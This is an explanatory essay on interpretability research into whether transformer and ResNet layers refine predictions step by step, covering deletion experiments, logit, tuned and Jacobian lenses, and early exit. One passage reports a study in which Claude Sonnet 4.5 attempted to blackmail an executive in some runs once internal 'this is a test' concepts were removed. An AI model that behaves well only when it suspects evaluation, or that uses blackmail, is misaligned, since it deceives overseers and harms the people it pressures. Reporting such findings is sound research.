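Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient in four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. A cosine of −1 means the update points directly opposite the gradient, and 0 means the two are at right angles. The average cosine was negative for every block in all four networks, and it was more negative for the later blocks.

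In two of the networks, the first few blocks made updates up to twice as long as the state itself, while the later updates were much smaller. Removing the first block ruined accuracy, but removing most of the later ones made little difference. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the early blocks learn new representations and the later ones refine them.

The other two networks, one of them the 110-layer design of Kaiming He and colleagues, showed this pattern more weakly. Both have additional width-changing layers between stages, and Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that these layers build most of the new features. In either case, the small-update condition fails in the part of the network where the state changes most.

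They looked more closely at the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, especially at borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would turn a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The next block corrected a significant share of these images. Training loss fell steadily across the five blocks, but test loss rose after the last one, so the final state did not have the lowest test loss.

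If a block takes a small step towards a better answer, applying it again should help further. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block 20 more times, scaling down its output because the activations exploded at first. Training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. However, that gain is only about five images out of about 51, and the test loss went up.

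### The same measurement in Pythia

Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. For comparison, they drew 250 random vectors with the same number of entries and computed the cosines between them. The 5th percentile of these random cosines was −0.0006, and nearly all of the model's cosines were below that.

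Each vector has 8,388,608 entries, 4,096 for each of 2,048 positions, so each cosine describes a whole passage. The 95% is therefore a share of passages, not tokens. A layer could raise the loss at many positions and still have a negative cosine for the passage.

There are good reasons to take the result seriously. If updates were unrelated to the gradient, about half of the cosines would be positive. A small cosine doesn't imply a small effect on the loss, because the first-order change is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. Layers also use the residual stream to pass information to each other, so we shouldn't expect most of an update to improve the current prediction.

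However, a cosine of −0.05 means only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 99.75% is at right angles to the gradient, and the first-order expansion predicts that this part doesn't change the loss. But it could easily affect the loss more than the aligned part does through the higher-order terms, so the cosines aren't enough to show that the loss falls at every layer.

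The random baseline is also too easy to beat. Random vectors are spread evenly over millions of directions, but the two outlier coordinates in Pythia 12B show that a model's states are not. If updates and gradients are similarly concentrated in a small set of directions, they will have much larger cosines by chance than random vectors do. A better control would pair each update with the gradient from a different passage.

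That control would also test for a less interesting explanation of the consistent sign. A layer might add the same vector to every state, raising the scores of common words that a direct reading underrates. The cosine would then be negative on nearly every passage, even though the layer had refined nothing specific to the text.

The Pythia result is thus decent evidence that layers have a weak tendency to lower the loss, but it is poor evidence that this is most of what they do. A more direct test is to measure the loss of the prediction read from each layer. Belrose and colleagues did this with the tuned lens and found that perplexity falls with each successive layer. This supports the view that recoverable predictions improve steadily on average, though the prediction for a single token can still get worse from one layer to the next.

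### Deleting and reordering layers

Deletion experiments are the other main evidence for refinement. Setting a residual block's update to zero deletes the block, so the state passes through unchanged. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this to a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting a block that reduces the image's resolution lowered accuracy modestly, and deleting any other single block made no noticeable difference. In VGG, a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

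They then deleted several blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted, reaching around 20% with 10 of the 54 gone. It also rose smoothly as they swapped more randomly chosen pairs of blocks, and many of the reordered networks still worked fairly well.

Greff and colleagues took these results as support for refinement, since a network whose blocks adjust the same features can still work without one of them. Veit and colleagues explained the results differently. An input can go through each block or around it, so a network of n blocks has 2^n routes from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of the routes and leaves the rest intact. In their view, the network behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are combined.

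The routes are not really separate networks, though. With two blocks the output is

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

The second block receives a sum and is nonlinear, so its output doesn't split into one part for each route. Greff and colleagues also asked how a block could work with so many different inputs unless they all described the same features. The experiments suggest that neighbouring blocks share coordinates, but they don't show that later blocks improve on earlier ones. The reordering results are slight evidence against improvement, because if blocks made coarse corrections first and fine ones later, their order should matter.

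Belrose and colleagues ran the deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, removing its 32 layers one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and they describe the increase in perplexity from removing any other layer as nearly imperceptible.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports experiments that deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except at a few layers where the damage was catastrophic. A 28% loss is substantial for a single layer, so the models are robust only in a relative sense. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic for a Pythia model, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the same swap.

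The first layer is a special case in all these models. Lad and colleagues suggest treating it as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, so the first feed-forward output depends only on the current token. Without the first layer, every later layer receives a kind of input it did not receive in training. This fits nostalgebraist's observation that GPT-2's readings change abruptly after one layer.

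Reading h_20 in a 32-layer model amounts to deleting the last twelve layers together, so deleting one layer is the wrong test of whether an intermediate state can be read. Suppose token B starts 1.5 ahead of token A in a 30-layer model, and each layer adds 0.1 in A's favour, so that A finishes 1.5 ahead. Deleting any one layer still leaves A ahead by 1.4, but reading the state after any of the first 14 layers gives B, the wrong token.

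### Refinement or repair

Deleting an update may do little harm because the update was unimportant or because other layers supply the same information. Later layers, which now receive a different input, may also change their own updates to compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. If self-repair is common, deleting an update can do little harm even when it was large and important in the normal run.

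Lad and colleagues cite work on self-repair to support the idea that models contain parallel paths. Their own experiments, like those on Pythia 6.9B, compare only the outputs before and after a deletion, so they can't distinguish repair from the other explanations.

Two runs with the layer deleted can show whether it contributed little or later layers compensated for its loss. In the first run, all later updates keep their original values, so the final state changes by exactly the missing update. In the second, the later layers recompute their updates. If A's score falls by 1.0 in the first run and 0.2 in the second, the later layers have made up 0.8. If it falls by 0.2 in both, the layer added little to A's score in the first place. Removing an update also changes the divisor in the final normalisation, which can restore part of A's score even if no other layer changes its update.

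In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn on ten mathematics problems and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less.

A large change in a later layer's update could be repair or damage. A small change can repair less, but small changes can add up. If twenty later updates each shift by 5% of their length in the direction of a missing update of the same length, they fully replace it. The later updates in this model evidently didn't do this, because skipping a late layer still altered the output about as much as skipping an earlier one.

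That last finding does not necessarily contradict the harmless deletions in Pythia, because the two measures are different. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change in the output at any token, whereas Belrose and colleagues averaged over a large body of text. A layer that matters for one token in a thousand would look important on the first measure and dispensable on the second.

Repair after a deletion is compatible with refinement but is only weak evidence for it. If each layer moves the state it receives towards a better prediction, later layers will correct some of what a missing layer left undone. But a dedicated backup, such as an attention head that contributes only when another head's output is absent, would look the same in a deletion test.

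### How large the updates are

Jastrzębski and colleagues' derivation requires updates that are small compared with the state. In pre-norm transformers, updates tend to become relatively smaller with depth. Each sub-layer works on a normalised input, so before training its output has about the same expected size at any depth, while the stream it is added to keeps growing. Later layers could learn larger weights to offset this growth, but weight decay discourages that.

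In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the length of the stream grew rapidly, while the sub-layers' outputs grew more slowly. The ratio of the outputs' length to the stream's was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions showed a similar pattern. Lad and colleagues report that the feed-forward outputs in 11 models get longer with depth and peak near the end. This is consistent with the Llama results because Lad and colleagues measured absolute lengths, not ratios.

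Not every model follows this pattern. In Qwen 3, especially the 14B model, the later layers' updates stayed larger relative to the residual stream than in other models. Qwen 3 32B used all of its layers, and its early layers contributed less than its late ones.

Intermediate states can be far from the final one even when each update is small. Suppose a 64-layer model starts from zero and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the previous ones. The state has a length of √32, or about 5.7, after layer 32 and a length of 8 at the end. The next update after layer 32 is only 18% as long as the state, and this ratio keeps falling even though no layer refines anything. Yet the state after layer 32 is 5.7 away from the final one, which is 71% of the final state's length.

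Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, it was near zero at the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative until around the middle, where it turned positive again. They interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them, though they caution that a layer may erase one feature and write another, and the cosine would not show the new one. The part of an update that points in the stream's direction only lengthens the stream, and the final normalisation mostly undoes this. So the later layers may change the reading even less than the size of their updates suggests.

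The cosine between neighbouring states would not have shown any of this. It was very high at every layer, often close to 1, because all the states lie in roughly the same direction. High similarity between h_l and h_(l+1) is therefore weak evidence of refinement.

### Different work at different depths

The drop in update size near the middle suggests that the two halves of the network do different work. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters:

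- Detokenization: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention here goes disproportionately to the five preceding tokens.
- Feature engineering: up to about the halfway point, layers build features from the context. Logit-lens readings make very little progress towards the final prediction.
- Prediction ensembling: layers turn those features into candidate next tokens. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the readings start to approach the output.
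- Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that are no longer needed. Neurons that suppress tokens now outnumber those that promote them.

Lad and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. If it is roughly right, only the second half of the layers refine a prediction. The first half is harder to judge, because the logit lens can miss a prediction encoded in different coordinates from the final layer's.

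Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. The KL divergence between the logit-lens reading and the output began to fall at about the depth where the updates became smaller, and the overlap between the top five tokens of each rose sharply. In another experiment, they skipped a layer only at earlier positions. For most layers in the second half, this hardly affected later positions. These layers seem to work on the prediction for the current token and produce little that later tokens use.

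"Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?" concludes that deeper models mostly do the same work in smaller steps. Linear maps fitted from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The paper also found no sign that models rely more on later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. The linear-map result comes from one pair of models, and the result on difficulty comes from 20 questions per level.

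Curth and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion with their family stories, in which they controlled the number of steps exactly and every answer was a single token. In several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to give correct answers several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

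They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they updated all the weights, harder stories needed more layers, especially in the larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. When they made only limited changes to the attention weights, the answers appeared at about the same depth for every chain length. The number of layers a model needs to reach the right answer therefore depends on its training as well as on the question.

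The same study contains a clear exception to steady improvement. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the readings gave family relations such as "grandson" a very high probability. In the final layers of almost every model, that probability fell and the distribution became less certain. In the extreme case, Phi-4-Reasoning, the intermediate readings on ten-step stories were correct up to 50% of the time, but the final output was correct only 10% of the time, often because a blank line ("___") came first.

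Curth and colleagues think the prompt format may partly explain that case, since they didn't use the chat layout the model was trained on. For the general pattern, they suggest that the last layers may improve the model's calibration by spreading out the probabilities. Whatever the cause, the last layers made the readings match the model's output but also made the correct answer less likely.

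## Intermediate states that carry something other than the coming output

In Curth and colleagues' family stories, the last layers made a correct answer less likely. That finding still involves interpreting each reading as a forecast of the next token, with some forecasts better than others. But a readable state can contain information that isn't a forecast of the next token.

Attention in the next layer can read h_l from any later position, so the state at one word can influence every prediction that follows. Training therefore favors keeping information in h_l that will help three sentences later, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. No layer comes after the final state, h_L, so it affects only the prediction at its own position. Information for later tokens can disappear before h_L without hurting any prediction, and so can a working result once the model has used it.

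### What the Jacobian lens computes

The logit lens can find content other than the coming output only if that content is already in the output layer's coordinates, and the tuned lens is trained to predict the output instead. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates what a state tends to make the model output, now or later in the text.

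Suppose we change one entry of h_l slightly at position t. The remaining layers turn this into a change in the final state at t and, through attention, in the final states at later positions t′. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to its size. The Jacobian matrix ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(l,t) records the proportions: row i, column j gives the change in entry i of the final state at t′ per unit of change in entry j of h_l at t. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over all positions t, over t and all later positions t′, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens drawn from text like the model's pretraining data:

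J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(l,t)

They then multiply the state by J_l and apply the model's own output stage:

q_l = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens.

Network two, whose last layer swaps the scores of tokens A and B, shows how the matrix helps. At the second intermediate state, (1, 2.5), the Jacobian swaps the two scores, so the Jacobian lens decodes (2.5, 1) and gives A a probability of 0.82. The logit lens gives 0.18. The model's final probability for A is 0.88, because the last layer also adds 0.5 to A's score. The Jacobian lens misses this constant because its derivative is zero, but the tuned lens could learn it as an offset.

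In practice, the method differs slightly from the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the published code sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where states are atypical. Each prompt requires one forward pass and one backward pass per entry in the state. After that, a reading requires one extra matrix multiplication.

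### What the average keeps and what it cancels

The Jacobian on a single prompt combines a state's general effect on what the model says with its effect on that particular prompt. Suppose the state contains "spider" and the prompt is a question about how many legs the animal has. The later layers then turn "spider" into "8". On other prompts they would turn it into something about webs or venom. When the Jacobian is averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts, the step from "spider" to "8" contributes very little. The average mainly reflects the effect "spider" has in most contexts, which is to make the word "spider" more likely.

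An average can also be unlike everything that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared average and individual Jacobians in four open models and found that they can stretch vectors quite differently. They also worked out what survives the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J_l v is the product of three numbers:

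- the average size of the final states' response to a small change along v
- how consistent that response is from one later position to the next
- how consistent it is from one context to another

The lens averages the effect of a small change in the state over many contexts. If a change along some direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens ignores that direction however much the model relies on it. A document's topic tends to survive the averaging because it affects the scores of many successive tokens in the same way, while a word's part of speech tends to cancel out. A concept's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't contain it.

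Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the reading as an expected value of the model's future outputs. They prove that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the average later final state, provided the intermediate states have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from Gaussian, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection to the proof is fair, but Yan and colleagues allow for such departures. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the error from non-Gaussian states and the error from treating the remaining layers as linear both shrink in layers closer to the output. The larger errors in early layers would help explain why the lens fails there.

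Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect. Many link a position to itself or to a near neighbour, especially in later layers, so the reading depends more on the near future than the formula suggests. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the matrix from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens better at showing intermediate concepts.

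Even so, the reading predicts the next token poorly. Through most of the network in Sonnet 4.5, it had a higher KL divergence from the model's output than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, because they designed the lens to show what the model is working with. But the Jacobian lens therefore can't test for a close reading. If its top token differs from the output, the added matrix may be responsible, so the logit lens is still the right test.

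### From noise to concepts to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model only counted to five, but the readings from its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and words related to introspection, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token of the count.

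In another test, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Gurnee and colleagues read the states at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". With increasing depth, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and ended with "edly", the token the model had to write next. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

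In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise. From about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers, they show concepts that often persist over neighbouring positions. After that, they show the coming token. The lens's accuracy at predicting the model's next token is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps at the end.

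The early noise may come from the lens instead of the model, since J_l summarises more layers the earlier it starts. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, but they looked for a change at the same depth without the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country's state to the other's as the proportions changed. From about 38% depth, it stayed near one of the two and switched abruptly between them. So something in the model does change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no readable concepts.

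### Working results are not draft answers

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to work out the animal before it can answer, and the middle layers' readings contained "spider", a word the model never output. On another prompt, the readings went from "color" to "Mars" to "red", the answer. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it showed only fragments of words. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards, as its critics would expect.

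When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, readings of its intermediate states ranked 21 first at about 71% depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order by transplanting states between runs. The 42 is the correct result of the multiplication step, rather than a mistaken draft of the final answer that the model later corrected.

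Where the logit lens shows a working result too, as it did with "Mars", the state fails the test for a close reading. Steady improvement can still hold. Here are three invented readings for the sum, as probabilities of the three numbers:

| | 21 | 42 | 49 | KL from final (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intermediate reading | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Second intermediate reading | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
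| Final output | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both intermediate readings rank the wrong number first, yet each is closer to the output than the one before because the probability of 49 keeps rising. If the second reading gave 42 a probability of 0.85 and 49 only 0.10, its divergence would be 1.84 nats, and the readings would no longer get steadily closer to the output. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers rose through the ranks together before separating, which looks more like the first case. But these are ranks from the Jacobian lens, so they don't establish which case applies.

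### Swapping one concept for another

A word in a reading might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the state. Each token has a lens vector at layer l, its row of the matrix W_U J_l. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the state contained, swapped the two amounts, and left the part of the state orthogonal to both vectors unchanged. When they did this at every position and let the model continue, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

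They repeated the swap on 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the original concept with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top choice on 54% of questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the vectors for intermediate concepts, such as the two animals, took effect earlier than swapping the vectors for the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". J_l includes the average work of all later layers, so the vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", and swapping it would then swap the answer directly. If that explained the effect, both swaps should work at the same depth.

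Other states contain words that the model will use several tokens later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" was already in the readings at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. A comparison with the next token alone would count "fight" as an error.

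The swaps often fail. In a test with sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the reading before the swap. Country names worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers by the words for them.

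The lens vectors also account for only a small part of the state. At any layer, a sparse combination of them explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the same number of random directions did. That small part nevertheless strongly affects the model's answers in these tasks. Gurnee and colleagues derived a vector for each intermediate concept from the average states on prompts that implied it, then split this vector into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens components at their original values.

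For some tasks, the model computes and uses information that doesn't appear in the lens's readings. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage whose lines all break at about the same column, which requires keeping track of line length. During this task, the readings contained almost no numbers, and swapping numbers didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer to match.

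Content that never reaches the output can also influence behaviour. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive, its readings included "fake" and "fictional", which were not early versions of anything in its reply. When the vectors for such words were removed, the model said it was in a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180.

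### Comparisons, replications and limits

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. They counted how often the concept appeared among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, for several values of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst. The Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and substantial for the other four sets, which included order of operations and rhyme planning. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's vector.

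These prompts test what the Jacobian lens is designed to do, and their intermediate concepts are all single tokens, which suits a method with one vector per token. The ranking would be nearly reversed on a test of how well a state predicts the next token.

The comparison also showed that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its offset. This strengthens the suspicion that the common words Gupta and colleagues found in early tuned-lens readings reflect average word frequencies rather than guesses by the model.

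*J-Space* (2026), an article from outside Anthropic on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports results from the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The logit lens gave bland continuations such as "been" and "not" until after layer 26, when "spider" and "legs" appeared, followed by "eight" at layer 29. These results agree with those on Claude, but they come from a single prompt.

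Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since refined the method with their J++-lens. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the lens sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster and combines the eight matrices with fitted weights. The weights are fitted to make the lens show known intermediate concepts, such as the heart when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Eight weights per layer leave little room for memorising answers, but they do bias the lens towards such concepts, so finding them with it is slightly less surprising than finding them with the original.

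Anthropic invited three responses to the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the study's findings on an open-weight model, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache question how many things a state represents at once. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens vectors are active at a time in the middle layers. Dehaene and Naccache point out that many of these tokens are facets of one object or scene, so the true number of ideas is smaller. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only one or two of them were present at a single layer.

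The most serious practical limit that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is that the lens can show only single tokens. If a model is representing photosynthesis, the lens shows just "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question, an answer or a description. Some readings in the middle layers make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise.

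### When later layers overturn an earlier reading

Later layers can reverse earlier content as well as use it. Ostrow and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Halawi and colleagues that when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, those examples derail the model's predictions only after a critical layer. Suppose a prompt labels several glowing film reviews "negative" and then asks about another glowing review. Predictions read from the layers before the critical layer would favour "positive", and those read from later layers would favour "negative".

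This means that the readings before the critical layer are not close to the final output, since the two give the highest probability to different labels. Whether it also refutes steady improvement depends on how the readings change from layer to layer. If the probability of "positive" goes from 0.7 to 0.4 to 0.2, every step brings it nearer to the final output, even though the answer gets worse. If it first rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then falls to 0.2, the early layers move away from the final output, and steady improvement fails too. In both cases, a later reading is not necessarily more accurate.

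A model can also have a word available and not say it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts of this kind, which it calls suppressed, in the language model Minerva-7B. The table gives the number of prompts on which each lens detected the suppressed word:

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
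| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

The drop at the end suggests that the last layers push some of these words down. But the last band is also by far the narrowest, so a word has fewer layers to appear in. Eighteen of the 25 prompts use the same type of framing, which makes it hard to generalise. In 17 cases the word was still detectable near the output, so the model had ranked something else above it but had not erased it.

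An intermediate reading can be close to the output even when a word is suppressed in this way. If the withheld word ranks third in both, the two distributions may be nearly identical. Suppression is evidence against a close match only when the word has much more probability in the intermediate reading than in the output, and against steady improvement only when the divergence from the output rises between one layer and a later one.

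The layers at which a concept matters can depend on whether the model is supposed to say it. In one task, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude needed a concept's lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept. To name it, Claude needed the vectors in late layers but not in earlier ones. A word that appears in a reading from an earlier layer can therefore be part of the process that keeps it out of the output.

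Erasure goes further than suppression, because a later layer removes the vector that an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues both saw signs of it. Its effect on a reading depends on where the temporary content is written. In the two-token model, if the state is (2, 1) and a layer adds (0, 3) as a message for a later layer, the state becomes (2, 4) and the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.12. A later layer then adds (1, −3), which removes the message and brings the state to (3, 1), with A at 0.88. The divergence from the final output rises from 0.07 to 1.52 nats, then falls to zero. In this example, the reading at the middle state is therefore not close to the final output, and the readings do not improve steadily.

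Now suppose the layer writes the same message in a third coordinate that neither score uses, so the state becomes (2, 1, 3). Its distance from the final state, (3, 1, 0), is still about 3.2. Without normalisation, the reading still gives A 0.73; normalisation would make it somewhat less certain. When a message like this is written and later erased, the state does not steadily approach its final value, but the reading barely changes. The stream has many spare directions that can hold such messages.

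In the first version, erasure also misleads anyone who divides the final scores among the layers. The layer that wrote the message is credited with adding 3 points to B, and the layer that erased it with subtracting 3. Both layers seem to serve to change B's score, when the first only passed a message and the second erased it.

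## Training and architectures that strengthen or break the approximation

Ordinary training scores only a model's final output, so it doesn't penalize an early layer for adding information that later layers remove. Researchers can change this by scoring intermediate predictions too. Some recent language models also use architectures in which the final state is no longer a plain sum of updates.

### A loss at every layer

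Wang and colleagues, whose theorem showed only that networks with non-increasing errors exist, also proposed a way to train them, called layer-wise progressive approximation. One matrix W turns the state x_i after every layer into a prediction, and the training loss adds up the errors of all these predictions:

loss = Σ λ_i · ℓ(W x_i, y)

Here ℓ compares a prediction with the correct answer y. The weight λ_i is 1 for the last layer and 0.1 for each earlier one.

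Because all layers share W, the training pushes each layer to encode its prediction in a form that the model's output layer can decode. If each layer had its own matrix, layer 5 could encode its prediction in coordinates that only that matrix can decode.

When A is the correct token, the two networks that end at (3, 1) both have an ordinary training loss of 0.13 nats. Adding a tenth of each intermediate loss raises the total to 0.18 for network one and 0.43 for network two, which keeps its scores swapped until the end. Training with the added terms therefore favors network one.

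Wang and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet both ways and read every second layer through the shared matrix. These are the percentages of images that the 24-layer model classified correctly:

| Layer read | Ordinary training | Loss at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 42.42 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 74.79 |
| 14 | 0.11 | 80.18 |
| 18 | 2.43 | 80.67 |
| 22 | 49.38 | 79.90 |
| 24 | 76.70 | 79.76 |

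The ordinary model has residual connections around every layer, yet its output layer has almost no accuracy when applied to the states from the first 16. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be 0.1% accurate. With the extra losses, layer 14 is already slightly more accurate than layer 24.

Accuracy then falls by about a point after layer 18, and the loss rises from 1.01 at layer 12 to 1.21 at the final layer. So even this training does not guarantee steady improvement, because it rewards each layer for its own prediction but does not separately penalize a layer for doing worse than the one before.

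The three-point gain at full depth is probably not typical. The ordinary 24-layer model was less accurate than the ordinary 12-layer one, which suggests that the deeper model trained badly. At 12 layers, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 78.42% with ordinary training and 78.29% with the extra losses. On smaller image sets, the extra losses changed the final accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.0 points, which could be random variation between training runs.

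Adding the extra losses to a pretrained model works less well in the middle layers than training with them from the start. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning, layer 6 of a pretrained 12-layer model reached 24%, while the same layer reached 67% in the 12-layer model trained with the losses throughout. Fine-tuning barely affected the pretrained model's final accuracy.

The evidence for language models is more limited. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers, on six text-classification tasks with a loss at every layer, and accuracy rose steadily with depth. For text generation, they applied the loss only to layers 20 to 24, for a single epoch. Readings from shallower layers also improved, but we can't infer from this how much a loss at every layer would harm a language model trained from scratch. The harm might be real, because a state that has to predict the next token in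 the output layer's coordinates may have less room for information that later tokens need.

### Early exit

An early exit system makes a prediction from an intermediate state and skips the remaining layers if that prediction seems unlikely to change. It therefore depends on the intermediate prediction being close to the final one, and errors in this approximation change the model's output.

Yom Din and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 and a BERT with 24 layers each. They took their stopping rule from *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, or CALM, which Tal Schuster and colleagues published in 2022. The model stops at the first layer where the gap between the two highest probabilities exceeds

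0.9λ + 0.1·exp(−4i/N)

Here i is the token's position, N is the average input length, and λ sets how cautious the rule is. With λ = 0.8, the required gap falls from 0.82 at the start of a text to about 0.72 by position N. Being stricter at the start makes sense because an early mistake can affect everything after it.

The rule measures confidence, not agreement with the final output. In the invented arithmetic example, if a reading gave the intermediate result 42 a probability of 0.85 and the answer 49 only 0.10, the gap of 0.75 would pass the later threshold and the output would be the wrong number.

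Yom Din and colleagues adjusted λ until the early prediction matched the full model's top token 95% of the time, then counted the layers saved:

| | State read unchanged | State mapped by a fitted matrix | Additional saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 layers (5.9%) | 3.3 layers (13.8%) | 7.9 points |
| BERT | 3.5 layers (14.6%) | 4.8 layers (20%) | 5.4 points |

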